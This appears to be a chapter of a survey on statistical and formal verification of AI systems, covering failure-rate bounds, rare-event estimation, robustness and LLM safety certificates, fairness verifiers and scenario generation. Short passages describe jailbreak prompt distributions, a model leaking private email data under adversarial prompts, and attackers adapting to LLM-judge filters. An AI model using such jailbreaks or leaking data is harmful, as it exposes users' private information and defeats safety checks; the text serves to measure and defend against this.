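The calculation for a triage model that failed on none of 300 patients works for any number of runs. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

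For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is almost 3, so if n samples produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This approximation is close even for small samples. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports upper bounds of 0.07 for no errors in 41 answers and 0.13 for none in 22, while 3/n gives 0.073 and 0.136.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion runs, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure. If one run fails, the number rises to about 4.7 billion. At 3 milliseconds per run, three billion runs take 104 days on one processor, which is feasible for software that processes images. But if each run is an hour of flight, a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years. Simulated flights are faster, but the result then depends on how well the simulator matches real flights.

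Hoeffding's guarantee is additive and costs the same for every p. A multiplicative guarantee like NPAQ's, for example that p̂ is within 10 percent of p itself, costs more the smaller p is. Chernoff's bound, a relative of Hoeffding's, shows that it takes at most

n = 3 · ln(2/δ) / (ε²p)

runs, where ε is now the relative error. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 55,000 runs if p is 2 percent and 1.1 trillion if p is one in a billion. ApproxMC, the hashing-based counter, avoids this dependence on p because its SAT solver searches for violations instead of waiting for one to turn up.

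### PROVERO

A regulator may need to know only whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that checks this by sampling. NPAQ, an earlier tool that three of the four authors had worked on, could handle only binarized networks with about 50,000 parameters.

The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" if p is at most θ and "no" if p is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is between θ and θ + η, it may return either answer.

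PROVERO's building block is a test that separates failure rates of at most θ₁ from those above θ₂. It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

inputs and compares the share of failures with a cutoff between θ₁ and θ₂. A wide gap is cheap to test. With δ = 0.01, separating 5 percent from 10 percent takes 1,283 inputs, while separating 10 percent from 10.1 percent takes about 4.6 million.

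PROVERO therefore starts with wide intervals. In each round it tests one interval below θ, which may prove "yes", and one above θ + η, which may prove "no". If neither test gives an answer, it halves both intervals. It tests θ against θ + η, which needs the most samples, only once the intervals have shrunk to width η. Each test gets an equal share of δ, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ.

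For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true rate of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 inputs. Baluta and colleagues' baseline, which estimates p to within η/2, needs more than 55 million. Across their experiments, PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer inputs than the baseline.

These ratios overstate the tool's advantage. The baseline draws 12 · ln(1/δ)/η² inputs, but Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 2 · ln(1/δ)/η², a sixth as many. The adaptive sequence also does not explain the largest saving. In that experiment, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, and the median number of inputs was 83,121, almost exactly what the formula gives for a run that goes through every round and still needs the final test. Running only the final test would have taken about 19,000 inputs. The early rounds reduce the number of inputs when the failure rate is far from the limit but increase it when the rate is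 close.

PROVERO nonetheless works on large networks. The experiments covered 33 networks that classify handwritten digits and five large image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. For each test image, PROVERO checked what share of the slightly altered versions the network misclassified. On the digit networks, it took about 30 seconds per image and reached a verdict in over 95 percent of cases. On the large classifiers, it finished within 2,000 seconds and reached a verdict in over 98 percent of cases. ERAN, a sound yes-or-no verifier, timed out on all five large classifiers. On the digit networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once pixel values could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

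However, a "yes" from ERAN means that no altered image fools the network, while a "yes" from PROVERO with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001 means, with 99 percent confidence, that at most 0.11 percent of altered images do. Even a much smaller share can include an enormous number of failures for an attacker to find.

Baluta and colleagues reply that the share of failures is still related to how easily a network can be attacked. For each image, they looked for the largest alteration at which PROVERO still certified a low share of failures. The size of that alteration correlated with the size of the smallest alteration at which each of two attack programs succeeded, with average coefficients of 0.86 and 0.84. The correlation was much weaker for some networks, as low as 0.39, so although sampling is useful for comparing networks, it is a poor substitute for attacking them.

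### Finding rare failures

Plain sampling wastes most of its runs on inputs that are nowhere near a failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a technique called multi-level splitting to concentrate on the dangerous ones. It needs a score that measures how close an input is to violating the property, with 0 or more meaning a violation. In their main experiment the procedure is:

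1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top 10 percent reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches 0.

The estimated probability is the product of the shares of samples that survive each level. If each of seven levels keeps 10 percent of its samples, and 30 percent of those left at the end violate the property, the estimate is 0.1⁷ · 0.3, or 3 in 100 million.

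Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Multi-level splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs took about 3 minutes and missed eight of the 172. By the 3/n rule, the share of inputs that violate each of those eight properties is probably below 3 in 10 billion. Both methods returned zero for the 328 properties that cannot be violated.

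The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, but it has no (ε, δ) guarantee. Its estimates are correct on average only if the random steps explore each level perfectly, and the method may never find a violation that sits apart from other high-scoring inputs. The procedure would run forever on a property that always holds, so the user must choose a probability below which it stops and reports zero. Webb and colleagues advise against relying on the method where an effective adversary chooses the inputs.

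Language models pose another problem, because their inputs are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sequence cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a particular rare token is a model's top choice for the next token. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of Python tokens. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

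Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common. To correct for this, it weights each input x that produces the output by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. For example, if such an input is 100,000 times as likely under q as under p, it counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton choose q by checking which tokens push the model toward the rare output.

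Their other approach needs no example of the rare output. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This produces n² artificial activations from n runs, or about 4 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

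Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the second approach because inputs that produce some rare outputs are too hard to find. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen output is impractical, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

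The scoring makes the methods look more dependable than they are. An estimate of zero would have received an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. The true values are also noisy at the low end because they came from about 4.3 billion runs, in which a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times.

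Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero, and apply multi-level splitting to the activations, which can change by small amounts. Their method outperformed the recombination approach on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted far more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is the better way to err in a safety audit. Splitting starts from a fitted approximation of the activations, so its theoretical guarantee applies to the approximation, not the model itself.

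### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also uses random sampling but gives a worst-case guarantee. It replaces a classifier with a new one that adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives the winning label to a share of at least p_A > 1/2 of all noisy copies. Then the new classifier's label cannot change if an attacker alters the input by less than

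σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

in total (Euclidean) length, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sampling is needed only to find a lower bound on p_A, and the 3/n rule limits how high this bound can be. A unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies shows with 95 percent confidence that p_A is at least 99.7 percent, which gives a radius of about 2.7σ. A unanimous vote of a million increases it only to about 4.5σ.

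The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. An attacker may still fool the original with a tiny change, so a hospital that certified the smoothed classifier but installed the original would have no guarantee. Running the smoothed classifier also takes a lot of computation, which is why *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) calls it impractical for language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), certifying a smoothed filter for harmful requests took a million samples per prompt. A full set of certificates for 50 prompts took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

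### Certificates for language models

Most certificates for language models leave the model unchanged and bound its failure rate on a stated distribution of prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) start with a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and add the same random text to the start of each. A certificate gives high-confidence bounds on the probability that the model's answers are unbiased across the set. The random text comes from one of three distributions: arbitrary tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), or jailbreaks with small changes to their internal numerical representation. A certificate for arbitrary tokens does not cover jailbreaks, so each distribution needs its own.

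*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language of the same name for such certificates. Users describe a distribution of prompts as random choices from a graph. To test long conversations, for example, they make each question a node and link questions on similar subjects. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation. The program counts the conversations that contain a harmful answer, then computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of such a conversation.

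One such program generated driving scenes and prompted Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text as input, to say what the car should do. For right turns in the rain, the probability of an unsafe or incorrect answer was at least 90 percent. Another program found with 95 percent confidence that a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information on a prompt drawn from a distribution of adversarial prompts.

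These results show that models fail often, which takes far less evidence than showing that they are safe. If a model fails 29 random tests in a row, its failure rate is above 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The Lumos paper says that black-box certificates give "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". That may be right for large commercial models, whose parameters outsiders cannot see, but these guarantees are still weak for rare and catastrophic failures.

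In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study a single fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in how the model picks each token according to the probabilities it computes. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Their algorithm explores branches that seem likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the chance of harm. Unlike a confidence interval, it has no probability δ of being wrong, because every answer in the sum is possible.

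For one dangerous request to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the algorithm proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least about 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same limit of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, and its 95 percent interval ran from 0 to 4.9 percent. The test counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so the bound is meaningful only to the extent that the list identifies harmful answers, and a lower bound cannot certify that a model is safe.

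Other work uses certificates to decide when a model may act alone. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) bounds how often a model's decision differs from a reference decision among cases where its confidence reaches a threshold. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one raises the chance that the result is due to luck, so the method divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, a test of n cases with no differing decisions shows a rate below about 6/n, compared with 3/n for a single threshold. The exact guarantee also requires separate data for choosing the candidate thresholds and for computing the bounds. The main reported certificate uses the same data for both, which leaves more cases for each step but gives up exactness.

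### When the patients change

All these bounds depend on the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose a triage model fails on 1 percent of patients under 65 and on 6 percent of older patients. At a hospital where 20 percent of patients are 65 or older, the failure rate is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 6 = 2 percent. At a hospital where half are, it is 3.5 percent. A test of 18,445 patients at the first hospital might give an interval from 1 to 3 percent, which does not include the second hospital's rate. A larger test at the first hospital would only narrow the interval around 2 percent.

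This danger has arisen in practice, as when Epic's first sepsis model performed unevenly across hospitals. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with confidence thresholds for five language models. The thresholds were meant to keep the error rate at or below 20 percent on a set of science questions. On another set, about common misconceptions, the error rates exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

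A tester can bound the failure rate over a whole family of distributions. If no kind of patient is more than c times as common at the new hospital as in the test, the failure rate there is at most c · p, because each kind of failure becomes at most c times as common. In the example, older patients go from 20 to 50 percent of the total, so c is 2.5 and the bound is 5 percent. Measuring the two age groups separately is better, because the second hospital can then compute its own rate of 3.5 percent, and no mix of the two groups can exceed 6 percent. This assumes that the model does equally well on older patients at both hospitals, which may be false if those at the second are sicker.

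The same bound shows why very small probabilities can matter. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input that might occur in use. If some inputs are a million times as common in use as in the test, a failure rate of one in a billion in the test could become one in a thousand in use. For a new disease, or an attacker who can choose any input, c may be so large that the bound is useless. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which bounds the share of attacks that a language-model filter misses, assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Real attackers have good reason to change their attacks once they learn which ones the filter blocks.

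Another response is monitoring, which replaces assumptions about the new distribution with data from it. By PROVERO's formula, distinguishing a failure rate of 2 percent from one of 3.5 percent takes about 3,460 patients with known outcomes if δ is 0.05. An emergency department with 100 patients a day would need about five weeks, during which the higher rate would cause about 50 additional failures. That may be acceptable for a triage model that nurses can overrule. Monitoring is useless for a one-in-a-billion failure that destroys an aircraft, because the aircraft is already lost when the first failure is observed.

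A hospital can react sooner by monitoring the inputs. A rise in the share of older patients from 20 to 50 percent would be obvious within the first hundred arrivals, before anyone knew how those patients fared. But the hospital would notice only changes in what it records, so a new disease that left those values looking ordinary would not trigger a warning.

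## Verifying fairness claims about decisions on people

An overall failure rate can hide a large difference between groups, like the one between younger and older patients in the triage example. People often object to this kind of difference in hiring, lending and sentencing. To verify that a program treats groups fairly, someone must first define "fairly" as a quantity.

One such quantity is the ratio used in the "80% rule" from US guidance on hiring discrimination. Under this rule, an employer's selection rate for any group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. A lower ratio is evidence of discrimination but does not settle a case, because the employer can still argue that the job requires the selection criteria.

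### Three definitions

Suppose a program decides which job applicants get an interview. Demographic parity requires it to select applicants from both groups at about the same rate. If group A has the higher rate and c is the tolerance, the condition is

Pr[selected | group B] / Pr[selected | group A] ≥ 1 − c

The 80% rule corresponds to c = 0.2.

Equalized odds takes qualifications into account. It requires similar selection rates for qualified applicants in both groups, and similar rates for unqualified ones:

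|Pr[selected | A, qualified] − Pr[selected | B, qualified]| ≤ ε

|Pr[selected | A, unqualified] − Pr[selected | B, unqualified]| ≤ ε

A weaker version, equal opportunity, looks only at qualified applicants.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. If f(x) is the program's score for applicant x, and d(x, x′) measures how much two applicants differ in relevant ways, the condition is

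|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ · d(x, x′) for all x and x′

The constant λ limits how fast scores may change. A simpler version requires that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as sex, get the same decision.

### Why the definitions conflict

Let the program select 90 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones in both groups. It then satisfies equalized odds exactly. But suppose that 40 percent of the applicants in group A are qualified and only 25 percent of those in group B:

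| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 250 |
| Qualified and selected | 360 | 225 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 75 |
| All selected | 420 (42%) | 300 (30%) |
| Qualified share of those selected | 86% | 75% |

The selection rates differ, so the program violates demographic parity. Selected applicants from group B are also less likely to be qualified than those from group A.

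Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that no adjustment removes this conflict. Let p be the qualified share of a group, TPR the selection rate among its qualified members, FPR the rate among its unqualified members, and PPV the qualified share of those selected. The selected consist of p · TPR qualified people and (1 − p) · FPR unqualified ones, which implies

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

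If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but a different p, their FPRs must differ. To raise the qualified share of people selected from group B to 86 percent while still selecting 90 percent of that group's qualified members, the program would have to select only 5 percent of the group's unqualified members, compared with 10 percent in group A. The main exception is a program that never selects an unqualified person.

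Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for risk scores. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score. Unless the outcome is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect, the average calibrated score must differ between the groups among people who have the outcome, among people who don't, or both. This is why ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS could both cite correct figures in their dispute.

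Both theorems concern exact equality, so approximate versions of the conditions can all hold at once when base rates are close. A verifier can measure how far a program is from meeting each condition, but no verifier can find a program that meets all of them when the theorems rule one out.

### From two rates to a verdict

The interview program has a ratio of 0.30/0.42, or 0.71, so it violates the 80% rule. A tester who sees only a sample must allow for error in both rates. If each estimate may be off by 0.03, the ratio could be as low as 0.27/0.45 = 0.60 or as high as 0.33/0.39 = 0.85, so the test is inconclusive. If each may be off by only 0.01, the ratio lies between 0.29/0.43 = 0.67 and 0.31/0.41 = 0.76, which establishes the violation because the whole range is below 0.80.

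By Hoeffding's inequality, the tester needs 2,435 applicants from each group for both estimates to be within 0.03 of the true values with 95 percent confidence. To be within 0.01, the tester needs 21,911 from each group. The closer the true ratio is to 0.8, the more applicants the tester needs, and if it is exactly 0.8, no sample is large enough.

### FairSquare, VeriFair and Justicia

Three tools automate this kind of check. Each normally starts from a population model, a formal description of how common each combination of attributes is in each group.

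*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, which computes selection rates by integration. It translates the decision program and the population model into a formula over real numbers. The applicants the program selects from a group form a region in the space of attributes, and the probability of drawing one of them is the region's volume, weighted by how common each point is. FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find boxes inside the region and adds up their probabilities to get a lower bound. Boxes outside the region give an upper bound. FairSquare stops when the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the program is fair.

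In one example, a program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else with enough experience relative to their college's rank. The program does not use ethnicity, but in the population model, minority applicants tend to come from colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare proved that minority applicants were hired at less than 90 percent of the rate for other applicants. After the researchers made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved that this ratio was above 90 percent.

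The main test used Adult, a set of census records common in fairness research. In the scenario, an employer sets salaries with a program that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and women must get the high salary at more than 85 percent of the men's rate. The team trained 11 small programs, added versions of two of them modified to favor women, and paired each of the 13 with three population models. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 resulting problems, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. The unmodified decision trees did not use sex as an input, so they automatically satisfied the simple version of individual fairness, but several still failed the group requirement. FairSquare could not settle any of the three problems involving the largest neural network, which had three inputs and two hidden units.

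*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and runs the program on them. The number of people needed is not known in advance, but Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Recomputing its interval after every person and stopping once the result looks decisive raises the chance of a wrong conclusion. VeriFair therefore uses a wider interval that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

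With a permitted error probability of one in ten billion, VeriFair solved all 39 of FairSquare's problems in less than 200 seconds each, and was faster than FairSquare on 30 of them. It also checked a network with about 16 million parameters that recognizes sketches of dogs. The network was required to recognize dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85 percent as often as dogs drawn in the United States. The true ratio was about 0.59, and VeriFair reported a violation after about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 0.60, the run took 84 hours, and at 0.59 VeriFair had not reached a result after 96 hours.

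Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, used stochastic SAT. In this extension of the SAT problem, some variables are true with a given probability and the solver chooses the values of others. Their example is a program that decides who can get health insurance. It approves fit people with at least a moderate income, and less fit people only if their income is high. With F for fit, I for at least a moderate income and J for a high income, the condition for approval is

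((not F) or I) and (F or J)

The probability of approval is Pr[F] · Pr[I] + (1 − Pr[F]) · Pr[J]. The figures for the whole population give 0.41 · 0.93 + 0.59 · 0.09 = 0.43. If fitness and income did not depend on age, this would be the approval rate for people over and under 40 alike, and the program would satisfy demographic parity perfectly. With separate figures for each age group, the rate is 0.01 · 0.99 + 0.99 · 0.18 = 0.19 for people over 40 and 0.82 · 0.88 + 0.18 · 0.01 = 0.72 for younger people. The ratio of the two approval rates is then 0.26 instead of 1.

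Justicia can also search for the combination of attributes, such as race and sex, with the highest or lowest approval rate. This is useful because ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. But the published search algorithm uses the same probabilities of fitness and income for every group, so it would miss the age gap in this example. The three researchers later built another verifier that uses a graphical model to represent correlations between group attributes and traits such as fitness and income.

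| Tool | Method | What it needs | Largest models | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | Integration over boxes | Program and population model as formulas | Tree with 44 conditions, network with two hidden units | Bounds have no chance of error |
| VeriFair | Random sampling | Ability to run the program and draw people | Network with 16 million parameters | User chooses the error probability |
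| Justicia | Stochastic SAT | Program as a Boolean formula, probability of each attribute | Decision trees and linear classifiers | Exact if the probabilities are right |

Ghosh and colleagues report that Justicia is more accurate than the other two tools and scales better. But it rounds a linear classifier's weights to integers before verifying it, so the result applies to the rounded classifier. VeriFair is the only one of the three that is practical for large networks, and an error probability of one in ten billion is negligible next to the other uncertainties in a fairness claim.

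### Changing one attribute

Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to count how often changing only a sensitive attribute alters the prediction. They trained four binarized networks on the Adult data and switched gender, race or marital status in every possible input. On average, the switch changed the predicted income class for 19 percent of inputs.

The direction of the effect varied between networks. In the network with one internal layer, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1 percent of inputs and lowered it for 2.1 percent. In the network with three layers, it raised the prediction for 5.8 percent and lowered it for 10.2 percent. Changing "White" to "Black" lowered the prediction more often than it raised it in three of the four networks. The paper's text and table give opposite directions for the effect of marital status.

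NPAQ's guarantee allows each count to be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8. Errors of that size could account for the gender difference in the three-layer network, but not the one in the one-layer network. The actual errors were probably much smaller. For each network and attribute, the shares of inputs with a higher, lower and unchanged prediction should add up to 100 percent, and NPAQ's separate estimates add up to between 98.4 and 103.1 percent. But this mainly checks the largest of the three estimates, so the smaller ones could still be off by a few points.

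NPAQ gives every input the same weight, so these percentages do not describe real people. A proof that no input violates the requirement would avoid this problem because it would cover real applicants as well as impossible ones.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for proving that a neural network treats people alike if they differ in a sensitive attribute but are otherwise nearly identical. The tool places two copies of the network side by side and uses a solver to search for two such people who get different decisions. Small differences inevitably change some decisions near the boundary between yes and no, so the requirement applies only if the network's confidence in one of the two decisions exceeds a threshold.

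The networks had at most 50 units. For one trained on German credit records, the tool proved fairness with respect to gender and age in about ten seconds each, at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Confidence in a two-way decision is never below 0.5, so these proofs cover practically every applicant. For a network trained on COMPAS data, the tool found counterexamples to gender fairness at every threshold. For ethnicity, it found one at 0.99 and needed almost three hours to prove fairness above 0.999.

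That last proof may be worth very little. The network is right only 74 percent of the time, so few of its predictions should warrant more than 99.9 percent confidence. The solver also approximates the confidence, and the theorem that extends its results to the original network requires a margin of at least 0.01. Unless the published threshold of 0.999 already includes this margin, there is no room for it, because confidence cannot exceed 1.

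In *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence*, Gisolfi (2022) listed every counterexample to individual fairness for models made of many decision trees, because a single counterexample does not show whom a model favors. With the full list, an auditor can see, for instance, which combinations of sex and marital status the model favors.

### Wrong populations, biased records and disputed definitions

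All the group verdicts depend on the population model. When FairSquare used a model in which all attributes are independent, the verdict was "fair" for every problem it settled, which the independence assumption guaranteed. With the two models that allowed correlations, the verdict was "unfair" for 11 of the 21 settled problems. A company that supplies its own population model could therefore get a favorable verdict by leaving out correlations. In the test with dog sketches, the population model consisted of two other neural networks that imitate human drawings, so the verdict applies to drawings by people only if the imitations are good.

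Bastani and colleagues reply that a population model is like a precondition in any other proof, and that developers can fit one to data. They also point out that VeriFair can use real applicants as they arrive instead of a model. An unfair program might then operate for a while before the tool detects the unfairness.

More recent work also checks fairness while a system is running. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) take this approach, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) applies shields, which are components that can override a system's decisions to keep it within a limit. However, a shield that keeps two groups' selection rates close together may have to treat identical applicants differently, depending on whom the system selected before them.

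Neither a better population model nor monitoring corrects a biased record of who is qualified. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 applicants in group B are actually qualified, but biased managers gave bad ratings to people similar to 100 of them, so only 250 are recorded as qualified. The program selects 225 of those 250, or 90 percent. If it selects the other 100 at the same 10 percent rate as everyone else recorded as unqualified, it selects 235 of the 350, or 67 percent, compared with 90 percent in group A. A verifier would correctly report that the program satisfies equalized odds according to the records, although it fails badly in reality. Monitoring would not reveal the error, because the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done.

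Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on qualifications. This also lets an employer satisfy it by interviewing random members of group B, which does little for the group's qualified members.

Choosing between definitions is a value judgement, as the two programs that Albarghouthi and colleagues modified show. One was a decision tree that had failed under both population models with correlations. When the modified version reaches a low-salary decision for a woman, it overturns that decision with a probability of 15 percent. It passed under all three models, and its accuracy fell only from 79 to 76 percent. But a man and a woman with identical records now have different chances of a high salary, which violates individual fairness. People would disagree about whether this is a remedy or discrimination, and the correctness of FairSquare's calculations does not depend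 on the answer.

Albarghouthi and colleagues say they want to make whichever definition of fairness people choose checkable, not to add to the debate over definitions. For the same reason, Bastani and colleagues designed VeriFair's specification language to express many definitions. This approach is good as long as someone other than the program's owner chooses the definition, or the owner at least chooses it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the employer in the interview example could advertise a proof of equalized odds without mentioning that the program fails the 80% rule.

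## Generating random tests under formal constraints

VeriFair draws random people from a population model. Testers of self-driving cars need random traffic scenes, but most random arrangements of cars and pedestrians are useless as tests because the cars overlap or stand inside buildings. Control improvisation generates random items that all obey formal rules. Seshia and colleagues had this technique in mind when they first called for randomized formal methods.

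### Control improvisation

The technique grew out of software that improvises jazz. A computer-generated solo should fit the harmony, usually stay close to a reference melody, and vary from one performance to the next. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, turn these aims into a mathematical problem, which they had published in a simpler form in 2015. An improviser is a program that draws random items and meets three requirements:

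- Hard constraint: every item obeys a given set of rules. In a traffic scene, for example, no two cars may overlap.
- Soft constraint: with probability at least 1 − ε, the item also has a second property, such as being realistic.
- Randomness requirement: every item that obeys the rules comes up with a probability of at least λ and at most ρ.

Here ε is the permitted share of draws, not an error in an estimate. The upper limit ρ keeps the program from repeating itself. A lower limit λ above zero ensures that every permitted case can be generated, which matters when looking for bugs.

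Let I be the number of items that obey the rules, and A the number that also have the second property. An improviser exists exactly when

1/ρ ≤ I ≤ 1/λ, and A ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ, and I − A ≤ ε/λ

If λ is 0, the conditions that contain it disappear.

Suppose 16 traffic scenarios are legal, 6 of them are realistic, and no scenario may have a probability above 0.1. The realistic scenarios can make up at most 6 · 0.1 = 60 percent of the draws. Reaching 70 percent would require at least 0.7/0.1 = 7 realistic scenarios, so no program can do it. The tester has to accept 60 percent, raise the maximum probability to about 0.117, or think of another realistic scenario. If every legal scenario must also have a probability of at least 0.05, the ten unrealistic ones take up at least half of the draws.

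If 60 percent is enough, the improviser can flip a biased coin to pick one of the 6 realistic scenarios with probability 0.6 and one of the other 10 with probability 0.4. Each realistic scenario then has a probability of 0.1 and each unrealistic one 0.04. Fremont and colleagues prove that a program of this form works whenever any improviser exists.

### Why improvisers need counting and sampling

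A realistic problem has too many legal scenarios to list. The program must still count the scenarios in each group to set the bias of the coin used to choose a group, then sample uniformly from that group. Both tasks are fast if a simple machine can check whether a sequence follows the rules by reading it once with a fixed amount of memory.

If the rules are Boolean formulas, even deciding whether an improviser exists is #P-hard, because it is at least as hard as counting the items that obey the rules. Without a soft constraint or a lower limit, and with ρ = 1/N, an improviser exists exactly when at least N items obey the rules, so deciding this for every N gives the exact number of such items.

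Fremont and colleagues also give an approximate method that avoids counting. It draws from the realistic scenarios with probability 1 − ε and from all the legal ones otherwise. In the example with ε = 0.4, each realistic scenario gets a probability of 0.6/6 + 0.4/16 = 0.125, which breaks the limit of 0.1. They prove that the probability never exceeds the limit by more than a factor of 1 + ε, apart from the sampler's own error. The method needs a SAT-based sampler that is nearly uniform, the kind of property that Meel and colleagues set out to test.

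*Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) extends the problem to systems that face an opponent, where the improviser must meet all three requirements whatever the opponent does. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022) adds limits on cost.

### Scenic and VerifAI

Testers of cars and aircraft often describe their scenarios in Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Yue and several coauthors introduced in *Scenic* (2018). A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes. For example, it might place a car at random in any lane of an intersection, put another car 5 to 8 meters behind it, and require that both be on the road. About 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

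Scenic draws a scene, discards it if it breaks a requirement, and tries again. This leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted scenes unchanged, but it is slow if few scenes pass. The user writes the distribution, and Scenic does not stop one scene from coming up too often. An improviser, by contrast, works out a distribution that meets stated limits.

The first version of Scenic described only how objects are arranged, while the version in *Scenic* (2020) also describes how they move and behave. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) added full three-dimensional geometry. Earlier versions could label a car as visible even when a building hid it.

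*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that connects Scenic programs to a simulator. The toolkit searches a semantic feature space, a short list of meaningful quantities such as the time of day or the positions of the cars, rather than the pixels of camera images, which the simulator renders. A failure at a certain time of day could plausibly happen in reality, whereas a search over pixels often finds patterns of noise that no camera would record.

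The user states the property in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For each simulated run, VerifAI calculates the kind of margin that Seshia and colleagues recommend, which is negative if the run violates the property. The calculation uses the lowest value over time for "always" and the highest for "eventually".

Falsification is a search for the run with the lowest margin:

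1. A sampler picks a value for each feature.
2. The simulator runs the system under those conditions.
3. A monitor computes the margin of the run.
4. VerifAI records the result, and the sampler may use the margin to choose the next values.

Some samplers ignore the margins and draw at random or spread their points evenly. Others concentrate on conditions like those that produced low margins.

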